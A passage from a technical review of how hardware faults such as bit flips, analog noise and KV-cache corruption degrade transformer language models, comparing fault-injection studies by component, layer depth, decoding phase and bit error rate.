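| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 |

The harm is greatest when each error is just large enough to do its full damage. Most of a larger error's size has no effect, and smaller errors do little harm. The numbers are invented, but any component that limits the effect of a single error should behave similarly.

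The output and down projections have no such limit before the residual stream, so a few large errors can be enough. A check that reacts only to large errors would miss the combination that is most dangerous for queries and keys. Xie and colleagues built their selective correction method around this difference between components.

### Small noise in every number

Analog compute-in-memory chips are the extreme case of many small errors. They store weights as electrical properties of their memory cells and multiply by passing currents through the cells. This saves energy because the weights never have to move, but it makes every result slightly wrong.

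Work on analog noise presented in 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, found the opposite ranking of components, with the query, key and value projections the most sensitive. Its results differ from those of *ReaLM* and of Huang and colleagues because it studied a different kind of error.

If noise makes every output of the output projection wrong by about 10% in a random direction, the error is a tenth as long as the block's update and shorter still relative to the residual stream. Even an error a tenth as long as the stream would change RMSNorm's divisor by only 0.5%. The noise doesn't create the oversized coordinate that makes bit flips in this projection so dangerous.

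Queries and keys are more sensitive to noise, because each score sums products of two noisy numbers and softmax then exponentiates the result. If queries and keys have 64 coordinates, each about 1 in size, the 10% noise shifts a score by about $0.1\sqrt{128}/8 \approx 0.14$, which changes a token's weight relative to the others by about 15%. If the coordinates are about 3 in size, the shift is nine times larger, and the relative weight can change by a factor of about 3.5. Softmax limits the damage from one very large score error, but it gives little protection when every score is off by 1.

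*ABNAT* (2026), a paper on training transformers for analog chips, supports this account. Attention is split into parallel heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Analog noise made the attention weights drift from those of the clean model, and this drift accumulated with depth and varied between heads. Training that aligned each head's attention between a clean and a noisy run reduced the drift by 85.77% and raised accuracy under noise by up to 11.28 percentage points. A noisy model trained only to give the right answers could do so with attention patterns that differed from the clean model's.

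A ranking of components is valid only for a given kind of error. The evidence suggests that random bit flips in FP16 or a 32-bit sum do the most damage in the matrix products that write into the residual stream, while dense noise does the most damage in the projections that feed attention.

### Early, middle and late blocks

Xie and colleagues found early layers more vulnerable to errors. Huang and colleagues found the last three or four blocks most vulnerable, and faults in early and middle blocks did similar, smaller amounts of damage.

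Huang and colleagues measured a modest effect of depth. Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.20% on ARC without faults. A fault in one of the first 29 blocks lowered the score to between 81.26% and 82.21%, a loss of 3.0 to 3.9 points. A fault in one of the last three blocks lowered it to between 80.16% and 80.39%, a loss of 4.8 to 5.0 points. Depth changed the loss by one or two points, whereas a fault in the top exponent bit instead of a random one lowered the same model's BoolQ score by about 20 points more.

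Faults in the first 29 blocks all gave scores within one point of each other, while faults in the last blocks did an extra point or two of damage. Huang and colleagues say that the early and middle blocks correct errors by themselves, and that a late error leaves too few blocks for this. But if each block removed part of an error, a fault in block 1 would do less harm than one in block 20, which has 19 fewer blocks after it. More likely, some flips are so large that they ruin the token wherever they occur, while a smaller group of moderate errors fades if enough blocks follow. These moderate errors would account for the extra damage in the last blocks.

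They also injected these faults during the first-token step, when the model processes only the last prompt token. An early error could grow mainly by spreading to other tokens through attention, but here no other token reads the last token's keys and values before the answer appears. In prefill, an error in an early block can pass to every later prompt token, and every block after it spreads the damage further. Xie and colleagues also allowed more than one error per run. With many errors, the spread between tokens may outweigh the extra dilution of early errors.

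Experiments on models without hardware faults suggest that the first and last blocks matter more than the middle ones. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one block at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring blocks. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Changes to the middle blocks did little harm, and swapping two blocks did less harm than deleting one.

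Deleting or moving the first block was catastrophic in every model. Predictions spread thinly over many words instead of collapsing onto one. Swapping the last two blocks had the same effect in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first block works as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns a token into a vector. Without it, the later blocks never receive a normal input. The last blocks sharpen the final choice of word, and their feed-forward halves write unusually large updates.

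Xie et al. and Huang et al. may each have observed part of this pattern. But deleting a block imitates only a fault that removes the block's correct contribution. A block that can be deleted without reducing accuracy can still write 32,768 into the residual stream, which later blocks then process. The deletion results are therefore better evidence about moderate errors than about flips of the top exponent bit.

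Other fault experiments don't settle on one pattern either:

- In Llama-3.2-3B, Chai and colleagues found a vulnerability near 30% in the first block and much lower values after it. In GPT-2 the weak blocks were the first two and two near the end, and in Qwen3 they were isolated blocks late in the stack. With 5,000 runs spread over 28 blocks, each block received fewer than 200 faults on average, so some of the isolated peaks may be chance.
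- *DRIFT* (2026) tested diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. The first block was clearly the weakest, and the embedding layers were about as sensitive as the blocks or more so. The proposed reason for the embeddings is that every block reads their output at every step.
- *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) reports almost no pattern. Flipping two bits of a weight in Latte, a video model, lowered quality by 4.8% to 7.3% depending on the block. Attention and feed-forward layers were nearly identical, at 6.3% and 6.4%. Runs that included the top exponent bit lost 46.3%, and runs without it lost at most 3.4%.

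No ranking of layers holds across models and fault types. Where researchers measured both, the bit position mattered far more than the depth.

### Prefill, the first token and later steps

In every task, Huang and colleagues injected faults during prefill, the first-token step and one random later decode step. The table gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points for their seven English multiple-choice tasks and their four generative tasks, calculated from their published accuracies and averaged over three models.

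| Moment of the fault | Multiple choice, computation fault | Multiple choice, memory fault | Generative, computation fault | Generative, memory fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| First token | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Later decode step | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

On multiple-choice tasks, the first generated token decides the answer, so a later fault cannot change it. A computation fault is most dangerous during the first-token step, because it corrupts the activations of the token that produces the answer. A computation fault in prefill usually hits an earlier prompt token, which the last token may attend to only weakly.

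Memory faults show the reverse order, with 1.2 points lost in prefill and 0.4 in the first-token step. Huang and colleagues attribute this to weight errors taking time to show their effect and to the model processing only one token in the first-token step. The size of the error probably also matters, because a flipped activation passes on its full error, whereas the error from a flipped weight shrinks when the incoming activation is small.

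On all four generative tasks, a weight fault that began at the first token did more harm than one present from prefill onwards, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This is hard to explain, because a fault present from prefill also corrupts the stored context and so should do at least as much harm. The difference may be sampling noise, since a few ruined runs account for most of these losses.

The figures for later decode steps probably understate the risk. Huang and colleagues allowed up to 512 output tokens on HumanEval, so a randomly chosen step often fell after the useful part of a short program had ended.

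Sun, Zhu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about the first token. They injected faults into OPT-6.7B on SQuAD v2 only while it produced its first token, and replaced any NaNs with 0. At most 0.41% of runs gave a wrong answer, even when they flipped only exponent bits. When they injected faults at random points in an unprotected run, 2.62% of answers were wrong with one flipped bit, 4.87% with two and 8.56% with one flipped exponent bit.

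Part of the difference comes from the tasks. A multiple-choice answer is often a single letter, but an open answer can begin with an uninformative word such as "the", and the model can still answer correctly after a different opening. Repairing NaNs also removed one kind of failure from the first-token runs but not from the unprotected runs. The two groups also define "first token" differently. Sun, Zhu and colleagues mean the whole pass over the prompt, while Huang and colleagues mean only the last prompt token, which they process separately. A random fault in a long prompt rarely hits that token.

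How often faults strike each phase matters as much as the harm they do there. Sun, Zhu and colleagues found that prefill, which processes the prompt and produces the first token, took less than 9% of the running time in all their tests, and as little as 0.6% on maths problems with 180 output tokens. If particles strike a chip at a constant rate, few faults will fall in this phase. But if a faulty circuit makes errors when the chip uses it, most wrong products would occur in prefill. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 180, the prompt accounts for about 85% of the work in the linear layers, though it takes little time because the chip processes many prompt tokens in parallel.

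The isolated first-token step is a tiny part of either total. In that example, the last prompt token accounts for less than 0.1% of the linear-layer work. A single fault in this step does the most harm on multiple-choice questions, but such faults would contribute very little to a real system's overall failure rate.

### Decode steps that decide the answer

Some tokens in a long answer matter much more than others. Huang and colleagues injected faults into Phi-3.5-mini at decode steps 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on GSM8K and HumanEval. Errors at early steps were harder to recover from than later ones. Early tokens often set out the problem or the plan, and later ones fill in details. Memory faults did slightly more harm than computation faults.

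They then took a single GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at each of 16 steps, every fourth one from 4 to 64. At most steps the model answered correctly in nearly every run, but at two steps accuracy fell by up to 10%. This is unlikely to be chance, because if the true failure rate were 2% at every step, the probability of ten or more failures out of 100 at any of them would be less than one in 1,000. Other problems showed similar critical steps.

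Huang and colleagues suspect that the critical steps are those that produce numbers used in the calculation, and that a step producing a word like "the" can go wrong without consequences. They did not systematically identify the critical tokens, and they consider predicting them a hard problem.

A step is probably critical only if its token matters to the answer and the model is close to choosing a different one. If there are only two candidate tokens and their logits differ by 5, the preferred token has a probability of 99.3%, and an error has to shift the difference by more than 5 to change the choice. If the logits differ by 0.1, the probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5%, and a shift of just over 0.1 is enough. A very large error can change even a confident choice, but moderate errors should do most of their harm when an important token is only slightly more probable than an alternative. This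 would explain why nearly all the harmful cache flips in Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiments occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong without any fault.

### Faults in the KV cache

A bit flip in a stored key or value corrupts the model's record of one earlier token, and every later step reads that altered entry.

Faults in the KV cache usually do little harm. Huang and colleagues flipped bits directly in the cache on ARC, which lowered accuracy by between 0.23 points (DeepSeek-7B) and 0.78 points (Phi-3.5-mini). Faults in keys and values did about the same damage, leaving Phi at 84.16% and 84.28% respectively. A wrong cache entry affects one coordinate of one token in one block, whereas a wrong weight affects every token.

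The results for individual layers varied widely. Accuracy was 82.50% with faults in the cache of Phi's layer 8, but 73.33% with faults in the cache of layer 9. Huang and colleagues conclude that sensitivity depends on what a layer's attention does rather than on its depth, and suggest that the sensitive layers collect information from the whole context.

The evidence that layer 9 is unusually sensitive is weaker than the gap suggests. The two scores match 99 and 88 correct answers out of 120, so the test may have used as few as 120 runs per layer. With 120 runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, so the 9-point gap would be less than two standard errors. Also, the lowest of 32 noisy layer scores will look bad even if all the layers are equally sensitive.

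The pattern is clearer under heavier corruption. *KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models*, a post by an independent researcher, describes adding Gaussian noise to the cache of one quarter of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers at a time. Without noise, the model solved 87% of the GSM8K problems.

| Layers with noise in their cache | Noise rate 1% | 2% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 71% | 64% | 51% |
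| Second quarter | 79% | 51% | 20% |
| Third quarter | 79% | 86% | 81% |
| Last quarter | 43% | 12% | 1% |

The third quarter scored higher at 2% noise than at 1%, so differences of several points are probably measurement noise. The gap between 81% and 1% at the highest rate is far too large to explain that way. The last layers were the weakest, which agrees with the direction of Huang and colleagues' result for activations. The second quarter was also fragile under heavy noise, so the cache does not follow the pattern Lad and colleagues found for deleted blocks, where the ends were vulnerable and the middle was safe.

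The damage also depends on the token's position. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) measured how much analog noise at each position in the cache raised perplexity. Noise at the first positions raised it most, noise in the middle had little effect, and the effect grew again towards the most recent tokens.

The first position matters because softmax has to distribute 100% of the attention even when no earlier token is relevant. Models learn to send the surplus to the start-of-text marker, a token with little meaning that researchers call an attention sink. If noise corrupts the marker's key, the surplus attention of every later token goes elsewhere, and the attention pattern becomes flatter. Recent tokens matter because they carry the local context. A random flip in the cache of a long prompt will most likely land in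 the middle, where it does the least harm, which is one reason the average losses are small.

### How a wrong token carries the error on

A fault can ruin the rest of an answer even after it ends. Suppose a computation fault at step 20 makes the model write "−" instead of "+". At step 21 the hardware works correctly. The model looks up the embedding of "−", computes its keys and values correctly, and adds them to the cache. A numerical check at this step would find nothing wrong. All later arithmetic is also correct, but the model is continuing text it would not have written without the fault.

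Greedy decoding makes this irreversible, because the model never changes a token after choosing it. It can only repair the mistake in later text, such as with a correction or a second calculation. Otherwise, each later token follows from text that contains the uncorrected error, as in the age problem described earlier.

The cache experiments of Yamamoto and Matsuura showed that a changed token is often harmless. The harm depends on whether the new token changes a fact that later steps use. In a program, a different variable name does no damage if the model uses it consistently, but a different comparison operator can make the program fail.

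A fault that does not change the current token can still leave an error in the key-value cache. If the fault strikes block 10, the token's hidden state is wrong in the blocks after it, and those blocks store the keys and values they compute from it. Later tokens read these entries as long as they remain in the cache. Huang and colleagues are therefore not quite right that decoding continues normally in this case, with no further propagation. Their own experiments suggest that such errors rarely matter, because faults in the cache lowered scores by less than one point on average.

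With a weight fault, the numerical error never goes away. Each new token brings another chance of a wrong choice, on top of any mistakes already in the text. If a damaged weight has a 0.1% chance of causing a decisive mistake at each step, the chance of at least one in an answer of 180 tokens is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{180} \approx 16\%.$$

A computation fault with the same effect on one step carries the 0.1% chance only once, apart from any errors it leaves in the cache. This fits the results on generative tasks, where memory faults do more damage than computation faults at all three moments.

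## What happens as the error rate rises

The large campaigns injected one fault per run, but hardware that runs at low voltage or without error correction can corrupt many of a model's bits at once. Researchers simulate such hardware by injecting errors at a chosen bit error rate, and a short calculation predicts the error rate at which a model should fail.

### Predicting the threshold

Suppose a model has $N$ weights of $b$ bits each, and every bit flips independently with probability $p$. The expected number of flips is $pNb$. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights holds $1.12 \times 10^{11}$ bits, so a rate of $10^{-10}$ gives about 11 flips. One bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, so about 0.7 of those flips should hit one. The chance of at least one hit is

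$$1 - e^{-0.7} \approx 50\%.$$

Every floating-point weight has exactly one top exponent bit, so the expected number of hits is $pN$, whatever the width of the format.

| Bit error rate | Expected flips | Expected top-exponent hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| $10^{-11}$ | 1.1 | 0.07 | 7% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 11 | 0.7 | 50% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 112 | 7 | 99.9% |
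| $10^{-8}$ | 1,120 | 70 | about 100% |

If every hit ruins the output and no other flip matters, a 7-billion-weight model should go from nearly always working to nearly always failing as the error rate rises from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-9}$. A model with a seventh as many weights should tolerate error rates seven times higher.

### Sweeps on language models

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, built an injection tool called LLMEI and flipped bits in model parameters at rates from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$. They tested three distilled reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, they used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They ran ten trials per setting and sorted the corrupted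 answers into four types:

- Logical corruption: readable text with contradictions, wrong derivations or loops.
- Language drift: grammatical text that mixes languages, such as English and Chinese.
- Premature termination: the model stops before it finishes its reasoning.
- Token corruption: repeated or malformed tokens.

On the maths problems, flawed logic dominated at the lowest error rates, language drift and early stopping appeared at intermediate rates, and malformed tokens dominated at high rates. The change was abrupt on the programming problems. Flawed logic dominated up to $10^{-9}$, and above that rate all the corrupted answers consisted of malformed tokens.

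The first stage of this sequence is weak evidence that a few flips damage reasoning. At an error rate of $10^{-12}$, even an 8-billion-weight model in 32-bit precision averages only 0.26 flips per trial, so about three in four trials have no flips. Most of the flawed logic at that rate is probably the models' ordinary mistakes on hard problems. The later stages are stronger evidence of damage from flips, because a fault-free model rarely writes malformed tokens.

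Wen and colleagues attribute the sharp change in programming results to strict syntax, since a small error can make a whole program unusable. That could explain a sudden fall in the score, but not why the text turns into malformed tokens. A simpler explanation for the collapse is the number of hits, which is about seven for a 7-billion-weight model at an error rate of $10^{-9}$. This does not explain why the maths results changed more gradually, but the two tasks used different models, so the difference may not come from the tasks.

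They also injected errors into one component at a time on the maths problems. With errors in the attention or feed-forward weights, the answers went from flawed logic to malformed tokens as the error rate rose from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-8}$. With errors in the output head, the answers degraded more gradually, showing a mixture of language drift and early stopping at $10^{-7}$. The model tolerated errors in the embedding table best, still producing some meaningful output at $10^{-7}$.

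Much of this ranking follows from how many weights a component has and how often the model reads them. Feed-forward layers hold over 60% of the parameters. In a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the embedding table has about 0.5 billion weights in 152,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. For an answer that uses 1,500 different tokens, the model reads only 1% of the rows. At an error rate of $10^{-7}$, the table should have about 54 faults in the top exponent bit, but the model would read about 0.5 of them on average. The feed-forward layers would have over 400, and the model reads all of them at every step.

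By this count, larger models should also fail at lower error rates. Some did begin to degrade at lower rates, and several smaller models kept a non-zero score over a wider range of rates, but Wen and colleagues found that size alone did not determine robustness.

A sweep by Ko and colleagues allows a closer check because it used BF16 models and 100 trials per error rate. They flipped bits in both weights and activations and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a four-choice school science test. Llama-3.1-8B was noticeably worse at $10^{-10}$, and every trial was at chance by $10^{-9}$. Some trials of Llama-3.2-1B collapsed at $10^{-10}$ and most did at $10^{-9}$. Both results are within the predicted range for models of several billion weights, although the smaller model failed at a lower error rate than its weight count suggests.

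Wen and colleagues do not give their models' number format, and the example they use to describe their tool is in FP32. The format does not change the expected number of hits, but an FP16 model could tolerate more of them because each is far less extreme than in BF16 or FP32.

Ko and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, an image classifier without attention. It was unaffected at error rates up to $10^{-9}$, some trials collapsed at $10^{-8}$, and most scored near zero at $10^{-7}$. They suggest that language models are more fragile because attention and residual connections spread and preserve errors. Model size may explain much of the difference. ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, so the expected number of hits is 0.26 at $10^{-8}$ and 2.6 at $10^{-7}$. If every hit caused collapse, 23% of trials would collapse at $10^{-8}$ and 93% at $10^{-7}$, close to the observed results.

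### Where the prediction fails

Even a flip in the top exponent bit does not always cause collapse. When Ko and colleagues flipped only these bits in Llama-3.2-1B, at an average of about 1.5 flips per trial, 10 trials in 100 collapsed. If every flip had caused collapse, about 78 would have. At a tenth of that rate, 1 trial in 100 collapsed. Both results imply roughly one collapse per 15 flips.

Few hits were fatal because more than 99% of them landed in activations. Each trial exposed about 156 billion activation values and only 1 billion weights. In Sun and colleagues' campaign, activation faults seldom distorted the answer, while nearly every weight fault that hit the top exponent bit of Qwen2.5-7B probably did. The assumption that every hit is fatal is therefore much more accurate for weights than for activations.

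Leaving out activations underestimates the damage. At an error rate of $10^{-10}$, Llama-3.2-1B should have about 0.1 hits in its weights and 16 in its activations. If one activation hit in 15 is fatal, activations cause about one fatal hit per trial. This explains why the model began to collapse at a rate it would probably have survived if only its weights had been exposed to faults.

Errors in lower exponent bits also begin to matter as the rate rises. Ko and colleagues saw severe losses from them at a rate of around $10^{-8}$ in Llama-3.2-1B. Errors in sign and mantissa bits had little effect until the rate reached $10^{-5}$.

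The calculation also assumes that flips are independent, but real ones often come in groups, as in the simulations of Tung and colleagues. If every event flipped 32 adjacent bits, as some memory failures do, the 11 expected flips at $10^{-10}$ would come from only 0.35 events on average, each corrupting two 16-bit weights completely. The chance of any damage would fall from 50% to 30%, but each event would be worse. The failure rate therefore depends on the pattern of the errors as well as the bit error rate.

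### Models without exponent bits

The calculation does not apply to integer weights, which have no exponent. Liu and Chen's 8-bit OPT-125M stayed close to normal in most trials at an error rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$.

Binary models tolerate far higher error rates. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) covers two BERT-style classifiers whose weights take only two values, equal in size and opposite in sign. The first kept its accuracy up to a rate of about 0.05 with 4-bit activations and about 0.02 with 8-bit activations. At 0.1, the 4-bit version scored 66% and the 8-bit version 50%, which is chance on a two-way task. As the rate rose from zero to 0.1, the second model's accuracy fell 12% with 8-bit activations and 3.7% with 1-bit activations.

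The size of the errors explains this tolerance. A flipped binary weight changes sign, so it shifts the output by twice its normal contribution. Suppose an output adds $n$ contributions of similar size and random sign. The correct sum is then about $\sqrt{n}$ times one contribution, while the error from a fraction $p$ of flipped weights is about $2\sqrt{pn}$ times one contribution. The relative error is

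$$\frac{2\sqrt{pn}}{\sqrt{n}} = 2\sqrt{p},$$

or 28% at a rate of 0.02, 45% at 0.05 and 63% at 0.1. The output becomes unreliable only when the error is a large part of it, and no single flip can cause that. Activations with fewer bits helped further, probably because coarse rounding removes some of the smaller errors.

### Flips in one value out of a hundred

Some experiments with ordinary models use error rates as high as those for binary models. In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) flipped one random bit in 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 10% of a model's values. Because these percentages count values rather than bits, flipping one bit in 1% of FP32 values gives a bit error rate of about $3 \times 10^{-4}$.

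The losses at 1% were large, but most models still worked:

| Model and task | Without faults | With flips in 1% of values |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 87.64% | 70.27% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 (positive or negative reviews) | 92.73% | 75.61% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 44.41% | 32.35% |
| Gemma 2 2B, perplexity on Wikitext | 23.45 | 60.64 |

On SST-2, GPT-2 scored 81.31% with flips in 0.1% of values and 60.81% with flips in 10%.

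These scores are hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Chen and colleagues counted 124 million weights in GPT-2, of which only 1,445 exceeded 2 in magnitude. Flips in 1% of all the weights would hit about 39,000 top exponent bits in FP32, and by their analysis nearly all of the weights hit there would grow by a factor of about $10^{38}$. Ko and colleagues saw models fail at rates hundreds of thousands of times lower. *SANAI* (2026), a paper on protecting weights with error-correcting codes, also found that unprotected language models scored at chance at every non-zero rate tested, from 1% of bits upwards. Perplexity reached the cap of one million in models below 3 billion parameters and was between 100 and 100,000 in larger ones.

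The lowest rate in *SANAI* is about 30 times the rate that Chen and colleagues call 1%, so the two results do not directly conflict. But the arithmetic and the BF16 sweep both predict that GPT-2 would be ruined. Something in the injection procedure probably kept the errors smaller than described, so the mild losses are not good evidence that floating-point models tolerate such rates.

The ranking of components may be more reliable. Chen and colleagues tested one component of GPT-2 at a time, first flipping bits in 1% of its values and then flipping a fixed number of bits.

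| Component | MMLU accuracy, 1% of its values | SST-2 accuracy, 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 45.17% | 92.73% |
| Embedding | 29.10% | 88.34% |
| Attention | 31.32% | 90.45% |
| Feed-forward | 39.20% | 92.23% |
| Normalisation | 43.10% | 89.43% |

Normalisation is the second most sensitive component when every component receives the same number of flips. It seems the safest when the same percentage of weights is flipped in each, because GPT-2's normalisation layers have only about 38,000 weights. Flipping 1% of them takes fewer than 400 flips, while flipping 1% of the feed-forward weights takes more than half a million.

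Embeddings were the most sensitive component here but the most robust in the experiments of Wen and colleagues. The different error rates could explain both results. With flips in 1% of values, each 768-number vector in GPT-2's embedding table contains about eight wrong numbers, so nearly every token enters the model damaged. At a rate of $10^{-8}$, very few vectors contain any errors. GPT-2 also reuses its embedding table as the output head, so errors in the table can affect both the model's input and its output, whereas Wen and colleagues injected errors into the two separately.

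Chen and colleagues also found that flips in activations near the input did more harm than flips near the output, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' early-layer result. Faults during fine-tuning lowered GPT-2's score more than faults during inference. With flips in 1% of all values, accuracy was 69.89% for faults in fine-tuning and 75.61% for faults in inference. Chen and colleagues used this finding to train models with injected faults as a defence.

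### Which abilities fail first

A damaged model loses some abilities faster than others. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, measured the order of loss in eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used seven kinds of damage, none of them a bit flip. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were compression methods, two that delete weights (Wanda and SparseGPT) and one that rounds them (GPTQ).

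They posed each of 16 tasks in four ways. The model chose from given options, wrote only the answer, wrote it inside a small JSON template, or wrote it twice separated by a comma. They then corrected the scores for guessing. If $a_0$ is the accuracy before damage, $a$ the accuracy after it and $\kappa$ the score from guessing, the share of ability that remains is

$$c = \frac{a-\kappa}{a_0-\kappa} \approx e^{-nh}.$$

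Here $h$ measures how strong the damage is and is the same for every task, while $n$ measures how fragile one task is in one format. The equation explained 87% to 95% of the variation under noise, zeroing and neuron removal.

Different kinds of random damage to the same model made tasks fail in nearly the same order, with a median correlation of 0.90 between pairs. Compression made them fail in a similar order to random damage, with a median correlation of 0.875. However, under GPTQ, different models lost their abilities in different orders, and only 10 of 16 combinations of long task and model kept their place in the order.

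The answer format had the largest effect. Compared with choosing from options, $n$ was 1.5 times as large when the model wrote only the answer, 2.5 times as large when it answered in JSON and 8 times as large when it wrote the answer twice. So a model that keeps 80% of its ability when it chooses from options should keep about 72% when it writes only the answer, 57% when it answers in JSON and 17% when it writes the answer twice.

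Tasks on which the undamaged model was more confident also survived longer. Wang and Bagci measured confidence by the margin $\mu$, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. The model still answers correctly as long as damage shifts this gap by less than $\mu$. If the variance of the shift grows in proportion to $h$, its typical size grows as $\sqrt{h}$, so the answer fails when $h$ reaches about $\mu^2$, and $n$ should be proportional to $1/\mu^2$. The measured exponent was 1.95, compared with the predicted 2. Facts with rare answers failed before facts with common ones.

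This order may not hold for random flips in floating-point weights. If an error rate ruins half the runs and leaves the other half untouched, every task loses half its ability on average, however fragile it is. A fixed order should appear only when damage is moderate and affects most runs, as with noise or with flips in integer or binary weights.

Correcting for guessing is still useful for hardware faults because it can reverse a ranking based on raw percentage points. Wang and Bagci applied the correction to the campaign of Huang and colleagues, where programming and BoolQ had lost the most points. After correction, two-way multiple choice had lost 12–24% of its ability and GSM8K only 3.6%. This doesn't show that short answers are always more fragile, because some of the faults struck the step that produced the short answer.

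### Error rates of real hardware

Wen and colleagues list typical bit error rates for four kinds of hardware:

| Hardware | Bit error rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre memory with ECC | $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-11}$ | A 2009 field study of server memory |
| On-chip memory at normal voltage | $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-8}$ | No source given |
| On-chip memory at reduced voltage | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 2017 work on memory near its minimum voltage |
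| Systems exposed to radiation | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | A 2021 study of errors in GPU memory |

These figures have no time span, so they are hard to compare with a sweep of error rates. An injection experiment sets the share of wrong bits during a run, while in real memory that share depends on how often errors occur and how soon the hardware corrects them.

Field data suggest a much lower rate for protected GPU memory. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 A40 and A100 GPUs logged 32 double-bit errors, or about one per GPU every 62 years. ECC corrected single-bit errors, and the system did not log them. Memory failures interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run at a similar rate, about one per GPU every 34 years.

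If each GPU has about 40 GB of memory, the Delta figure is roughly $10^{-17}$ wrong bits per bit per hour. Without repair, these errors would take about a thousand years to reach $10^{-10}$ wrong bits per bit, the level at which a 7-billion-weight model has an even chance of a flip in at least one weight's top exponent bit. They normally stop a job rather than corrupt its answers. The average understates the rate on some bad devices, since most of the double-bit errors occurred during the machine's testing phase and affected only six GPUs.

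Uncorrected memory is much less reliable, especially the stacked kind used in AI chips. Ko and colleagues cite fleet data showing 0.07 errors per device per month for ordinary DDR4 server memory and 35 for HBM2, an older generation of stacked memory. The workloads differ, so the factor of 500 is only a rough comparison.

Radiation in orbit raises the error rate. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), a Google study, reports a proton-beam test of a TPU, the company's AI chip. Its memory had one uncorrectable error for every 44 rad of radiation. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), a shielded chip in low orbit would receive about 150 rad a year. If radiation in orbit does as much harm per rad as the beam, that would cause three or four uncorrectable errors a year, about 200 times the Delta rate. This is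 still far too few to raise the error rate in a model's memory to $10^{-6}$. But the chip's processing logic and on-chip memory were the most sensitive parts, and their errors mostly went unreported.

Single-fault campaigns are more relevant than error-rate sweeps for ordinary servers with ECC. The main risk there is a defective arithmetic circuit, which may keep making the same mistake, so a bit error rate describes it poorly. The sweeps matter more for devices without ECC and for accelerators that save energy by running at low voltage. Every weight normally passes through on-chip memory before the chip uses it, so an error rate there applies to the whole model. At a bit error rate of $10^{-8}$, a floating-point model with 7 billion weights would have about 70 flips of the top exponent bit in each forward pass, so a chip with that error rate would need error correction or integer weights.

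## Single bits that can ruin a model

Liu and Chen found single flips that ruined 8-bit models, even though a flip in an 8-bit integer weight can't produce an enormous number. Every 8-bit weight has a top bit, but hardly any of those bits are dangerous, so the damage must depend on which weight the flip hits.

### An outlier channel in an 8-bit model

Random bit flips made OPT-125M collapse in 26 of Liu and Chen's 500 trials. The model's linear layers hold about 680 million bits, so at a bit error rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits, varying by a few hundred. The trials with a collapse therefore had nearly the same number of flips as the others, and only the positions differed.

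The flips that Liu and Chen isolated as single points of failure all changed weights that multiply the same input channel. That channel reaches a magnitude of about 6, while the channels around it mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. A weight change of $\delta W$ changes the output by $x\,\delta W$, where $x$ is the input, so the same flip causes at least $6/0.2 = 30$ times as much error through the outlier channel as through an ordinary one. If the flip changes the weight by 0.5, the output error is about 3 through the outlier channel and at most 0.1 through an ordinary one.

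They also verified a single point of failure in each of three models, in each case a flip of the top bit of one INT8 weight in one of the first three blocks. The table gives the largest value of that weight's input channel on ordinary text and the channel's rank among the matrix's input channels.

| Model | Matrix with the flipped weight | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Channel's largest value | Channel's rank |
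|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | First feed-forward matrix | 25.17 | 2,480 | 7.81 | 2nd of 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | Value projection | 5.18 | 21,800 | 9.44 | 1st of 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gate projection | 6.13 | 428,000 | 141 | 1st of 3,584 |

The three matrices in the table all read from the residual stream, just after a normalisation, rather than write into it. An INT8 weight error is never huge by itself, so it needs a large input to ruin the model, and these matrices receive the outlier channels directly. In the experiments on FP16 activations and 32-bit sums, by contrast, the output and down projections, which write into the stream, did the most damage.

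### Rotation as a test of the explanation

The match with outlier channels does not prove that they cause the collapse. To test this, Liu and Chen changed the channels without changing what the model computes. If $X$ holds the activations, $W$ the weights and $Q$ is a rotation (a matrix that keeps all lengths the same), then

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W).$$

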